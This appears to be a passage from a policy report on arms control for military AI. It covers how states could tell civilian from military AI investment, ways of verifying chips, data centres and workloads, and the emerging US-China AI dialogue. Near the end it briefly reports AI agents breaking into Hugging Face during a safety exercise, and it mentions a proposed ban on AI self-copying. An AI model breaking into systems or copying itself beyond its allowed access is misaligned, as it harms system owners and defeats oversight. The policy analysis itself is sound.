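The arming model would fail in a surprise attack, because the victim would have no preceding crisis in which to convert commercial AI to military use. Even a two-week head start could then be decisive.

If a war lasts for years, by contrast, a state can fight with what it converts after the fighting starts, so the size of its industry matters again even if conversion is slow. When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, it had fewer than 300 aircraft, none of them fit for combat. It then had time to order thousands of engines and restrict civilian use of electricity in important industrial areas.

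The two sides may also disagree about how long conversion takes. Suppose it takes a year but a rival believes it takes two weeks. The rival will count every commercial chip as a weapon and may attack a state that could not yet have used those chips militarily. If the rival instead believes conversion takes five years, it may not look for hidden work until it is too late.

The most serious problem is that software does not convert to military use at a steady rate. The first working military version may take a year of data collection and trials, but engineers can copy it onto another thousand chips in an afternoon. A state could spend that year working in secret with a few dozen chips, too few to detect by satellite, and then run the finished system across its commercial data centres in the first two weeks of a crisis. Its rival would have to worry about both the hidden programme, which would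 determine whether the army could use the commercial chips, and the visible stock of chips, which would determine how widely the army could use the system. A state could not expand a weapon this way if it also needed new missiles or trained crews, which an army cannot copy.

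## Could civilian and military AI investment be made easier to tell apart?

An inspector with free access to a rival's data centres might well find a secret military project running on a few dozen chips. But few governments would allow that access, because the inspector would also see how the country's companies train their models, who their customers are and perhaps what other military work they do.

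*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) summarises the argument of Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's arming to catch it cheating, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. Where no level of monitoring meets both conditions, states keep arming even though they would all be better off with a limit.

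Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors must see 60% of the activity at a site to be reasonably sure of catching a violation. The two sides can make a deal if the host can safely show 70%, but not if it can safely show only 40%, even if both want one.

The harder it is to distinguish military from civilian uses, the more inspectors have to see. How much the host can safely show depends on how widely its armed forces and civilian economy use the technology, which Vaynman and Volpe call integration. An inspector who examines one type of military drone may learn the weak points of others built in the same way. Widely used equipment also tends to sit near other things the host wants to hide. Even at a civilian drone factory, an inspector can learn how many military drones the country could build in a war and which buildings to bomb to stop production. The factory's owner may also lose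 trade secrets.

Distinguishability and integration together give four combinations.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects for agreement, because states hardly need inspections. 2 episodes, including long-range rockets since 1970 | Modest prospects. States restrict inspections or rely on their own intelligence. 16 episodes, including warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Modest prospects. States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them. 6 episodes, including nuclear technology | Worst prospects, the "dead zone". Adequate inspections would reveal too much. 5 episodes, including spacecraft since 1970 |

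Vaynman and Volpe tested these expectations on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. They counted five twice because those technologies changed enough over time, for a total of 29 episodes. For each episode, they scored distinguishability and integration, then studied treaties and negotiating records to see what states had agreed to and what had prevented agreement. For example, the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without any inspectors, because intelligence services could recognise a battleship under construction by its heavy guns and armour.

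The five episodes in the dead zone are cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and spacecraft since 1970. Only biotechnology produced a treaty, the 1972 ban on biological weapons. The treaty had no system for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union violated it through Biopreparat.

The authors grade 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support and five as neutral. Some of these grades look generous. The authors count motor vehicles as strong support because no agreement exists, but they record no attempt to negotiate one. They also give chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same scores, with few military uses and many civilian ones, yet put only biotechnology in the dead zone. The chemical weapons treaty has intrusive inspections and the biological one does not, so putting both technologies in the dead zone,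 or neither, would have left the theory with an exception.

### Anti-satellite weapons and nuclear inspections

The talks on anti-satellite weapons are better evidence because the United States and the Soviet Union both said what was preventing an agreement. Each recognised that a race to build such weapons could make war more likely. They tried to limit the weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time.

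By then many spacecraft could have attacked a satellite, so the Soviets wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the Shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a complete ban was impossible to verify because so many spacecraft had this ability. Inspections might have helped, but the administration said the information they disclosed could "create an unacceptable risk". American forces depended on satellites for surveillance and precision strikes, and businesses used them for shipping and surveying.

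Hostility alone doesn't explain why the two sides failed to agree about satellites, though it may have contributed. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended a period of détente, but by then they were already stuck on which spacecraft counted as weapons. They had also signed a treaty limiting long-range missiles that June. In 1987 they agreed to ban intermediate-range missiles, with inspections, but still could not agree about satellites.

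But they may not have wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons as much. From 1983 the United States was working on missile defences that might operate in space, and a government that wants to keep its options open has reason to complain that a ban cannot be verified.

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology were also hard to tell apart, yet most states accepted inspections. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons may make material that could go into a bomb, as long as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can check that it uses the material peacefully. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states tolerated inspections because nuclear technology has few uses. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns almost nothing about the host country's tanks or aircraft.

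In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviets would use inspectors to steal industrial secrets, though their concern was limited to nuclear technology. They also thought inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack, because it could check that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

The superpowers, however, pressed weaker states to join the nuclear treaty while keeping their own weapons. An agreement between equals, in which the United States and China opened their data centres to each other, would be closer to the anti-satellite talks.

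### How much of this applies to AI?

AI is not among the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe left out anything that cannot by itself be a weapon or carry one. That excludes components, technologies such as electricity that improve weapons, support functions such as communications, and the means of production. Chips are components, a data centre is mostly a means of production, and a general-purpose model, like electricity, improves other things.

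They think most of the technologies they left out are widely used and have civilian and military uses that are hard to tell apart, and no arms control treaty limits them. They don't count this as support for their case, because states would gain little from limiting electricity or factory methods in the first place. They draw on the history of other technologies to predict that controls on military AI will face "insurmountable" problems.

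They argue against an "IAEA for AI" in a 2025 chapter of the Kreps and colleagues collection. To check what a large model is for, inspectors would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it. This access might expose both military systems and a company's most valuable secrets.

The forecast is plausible for a site like Huawei's Horinger data centre, where an inspector looking for military work would also have to look through the work of banks and shops. But it assumes that inspectors need broad access, which several proposals are meant to avoid by narrowing what has to be checked.

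### Would superintelligence be easier to control?

Katzke and Futerman agree that arms control would probably fail for AI in general, but they make an exception for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at almost every cognitive task. A project to build it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy or army depends on it yet because nobody has it. That would put it among the technologies with the best prospects for an arms control agreement. A state could also train such a system on separate computers from those that run its military models, so that inspectors would see fewer secrets.

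They also argue that the monitoring would not have to be very good. In their example game, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets only 2, because it might lose control of what it builds or see its political system collapse, and the state that held back gets 0.

Suppose a state believes with probability *p* that its rival is holding back. Its expected payoff is 10*p* if it holds back too, and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) if it races, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. An inspection system that misses many violations could still give the state that much confidence.

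This result depends on how bad winning the race would be for the state. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the state would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back. If it were worth 10 or more, the state would race whatever it believed about its rival. Imperfect monitoring is enough for a government that fears superintelligence itself, but not for one that expects to control it and use it against a rival.

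Observers probably couldn't recognise a superintelligence project from outside either. Companies build the largest data centres to train and run commercial models, and a satellite picture would not show which companies were aiming at superintelligence. A treaty could avoid this problem by limiting every very large training run, but it would also restrict ordinary business. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms meant they needed much less computing power.

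Even a successful treaty of this kind would reveal little about other military AI. A company like Chang Guang could still use 16 chips to train a model to find warships.

### Checking chips, data centres and workloads

Some proposals focus on the chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exporters of advanced AI chips to ensure that the chips' location can be verified. One way is for a trusted computer to send the chip a message and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. This could reveal that a chip had been smuggled to another continent, but not that an army was renting a chip that was still where it was supposed to be.

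Inspectors could also visit data centres. Hickey raises this possibility by comparing it to the 1987 missile treaty, under which inspectors counted missiles, checked serial numbers and watched crews destroy them. Inspectors at a data centre could count chips, and they might notice a guarded room that only soldiers could enter. But an army can use a data centre remotely, and its work could begin the day after the inspectors left. Hickey thinks the idea needs more development. He also points out that confirming which model a weapon uses would be difficult, because engineers can easily change software.

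Another approach is to identify the type of work a chip is doing. A host might tolerate Gargiulo and Kulp's power measurements because they reveal little about a company's secrets. The measurements might help enforce a limit on training, but they would not show what the training was for.

| What inspectors check | What it could show about military purpose | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Where chips are** | That a chip has moved to a military base or a banned country | Military work at an approved site |
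| **Data centres** | Separate rooms, military staff, unusual security | Remote users, and anything that starts after the visit |
| **Type of workload** | Very little | What the training or inference is for |
| **Customer records and fine-tuning data** | A good deal | Front companies, and a later change of use |

An inspector could learn the most about military purpose from customer records and fine-tuning data, but these are also what armies and companies most want to keep private. The checks that a host could most easily accept do not show whether a site serves a military purpose. Better tools might help if they could confirm a single fact, such as that no military customer used a site last month, without revealing the underlying records. Someone would still have to verify that the records had not been falsified.

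### Limiting what states do with AI

States could instead agree not to use AI in certain ways, which might spare them from having to classify each other's investments. Vaynman and Volpe suggest this for technologies in the dead zone. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 similarly banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession, and a gas attack is much easier to observe than a secret stockpile.

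The United States and China already have one understanding of this kind about AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that in 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. The agreement didn't require either government to say what any data centre was for, but it relies heavily on trust because neither can see whether the other's officers simply do what a computer recommends.

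Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge the more general drawback that a state can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a small cyberattack but not for a surprise attack that decides a war.

Some limits on behaviour would still require states to tell civilian AI from military AI. A promise not to bomb civilian data centres would protect only the sites that both sides regarded as civilian. After Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres, Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had been testing whether the centres supported enemy forces. A government that wanted to break the promise could give the same explanation.

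Hickey proposes red lines, or bans on particularly dangerous abilities, such as an AI system copying itself. The bans would apply to both companies and armies, so nobody would have to decide whether a project was civilian or military. However, the two governments would first have to agree on which dangers they share, and Hickey saw no such consensus in 2024. Red lines would also leave most military uses unrestricted, since a model can choose targets without being able to copy itself.

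Hickey suggests a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies" to check that states keep to the red lines. The original Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. Under the digital version, members would test each other's AI models. The tests would measure what a model can do without requiring its owner to reveal how it works, which would reduce the risk of exposing secrets.

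Sharing test results is easy for models on public sale, because anyone can already test them, but much harder for military models. As Hickey points out, a state whose model could track mobile nuclear launchers would not want to reveal it. He therefore suggests starting with allies and, between the United States and China, with less sensitive subjects. This might build trust, but it would begin with the models that rivals already know most about.

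Hickey thinks the most promising way to tell military from civilian activity is probably for states to use AI to analyse data from their own satellites and sensors, though he says the idea needs more research. Faking images, heat and radio signals all at once would be harder for a state than fooling a camera. Such analysis could help expose a weapons trial, but it would be much less useful for work done entirely inside a commercial data centre.

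He also suggests limiting the weapons that use AI, because outsiders can see drones and missiles more easily than software. If inspectors could not tell which drones had the forbidden software, the treaty might have to limit all drones of that type. The treaty would not cover AI that armies use for planning, intelligence or cyberattacks.

### An "AI cartel"

In their chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose changing the technology to make its civilian and military uses easier to tell apart. They note that long-range missiles became recognisable partly because officials chose to put them in underground silos. Officials could make similar choices about military AI, for example by requiring it to run on different hardware or isolated networks, or to carry a watermark, a digital mark identifying it as military.

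They want a small group of leading states and companies to set these standards and enforce them. They call it a cartel because its members would have privileges and impose stricter rules on everyone else. They doubt that the United States could do this alone, since its chip controls have not stopped Chinese companies such as DeepSeek from building competitive models. An agreement between only Washington and Beijing would also leave out other governments and the private firms that have much influence over how people use AI.

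The chapter argues that the leading states would benefit because openly military systems deter enemies better and are visible enough that states could limit them later. Companies might join the cartel to charge governments higher prices, to keep access to valuable markets, or to get help with compliance costs. The chapter leaves the cartel's detailed rules to later research.

The watermark is the weakest part of the proposal. It could identify a marked system as military, but a state with a secret programme would leave the mark off, so an unmarked system would not necessarily be civilian. The cartel could punish that state only after someone discovered the programme.

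Isolated networks are more promising because armies already have reason to use them to protect their secrets. The superpowers likewise built silos to protect their missiles, not to make them recognisable. Separate hardware is harder to justify because it would remove much of the saving that draws armies to commercial equipment, and its main benefit would be to reassure a rival.

The United States and China might still accept some of these standards, since they have less to gain from hiding their military AI than a weaker state that fears an attack. The cartel would have to force its standards on such states.

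### The US-China dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed to start talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. According to TAG24, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would work out a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, thought leaving chip exports to separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. But the AI talks would then not cover the subject on which doubts about military use have mattered most.

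The two leaders met again in Washington in September. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The name comes from Trump, who prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general, so the talks are not limited to the kind of system that Katzke and Futerman want to control. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's Foreign Ministry also expected a round in November and confirmed that the two sides would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

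It is unclear whether the November round has taken place. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a November 11 report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes Bessent as saying that the work had begun "by establishing a new dialogue". In the reported remarks, he described what he expected from the talks but mentioned no meeting.

None of the two governments' announced aims would require either to explain what its AI investment is for. Bessent expects them to warn each other about serious incidents, exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, and discuss how to keep humans in command. The exchange of testing methods comes closest to Hickey's proposals and fits his advice to begin with less sensitive subjects. But a country could learn how another tests its models without seeing any results, let alone those for military models.

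The incident channel could also help states tell an accident from an attack. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If similar agents broke into a Chinese network, Chinese officials would have to work out whether an American company had made a mistake or the American military had attacked. Washington could use the channel to tell them quickly, but this would help only if they believed the explanation.

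The two governments have not yet settled how the channel will work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date and that it remained unclear which incidents would count and what each side would share. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist interviewed by VOA, said each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. Triolo thought the channel could remain useful in periods of tension, but that whether it lasted would depend on how well the two sides protected the sensitive information they exchanged.
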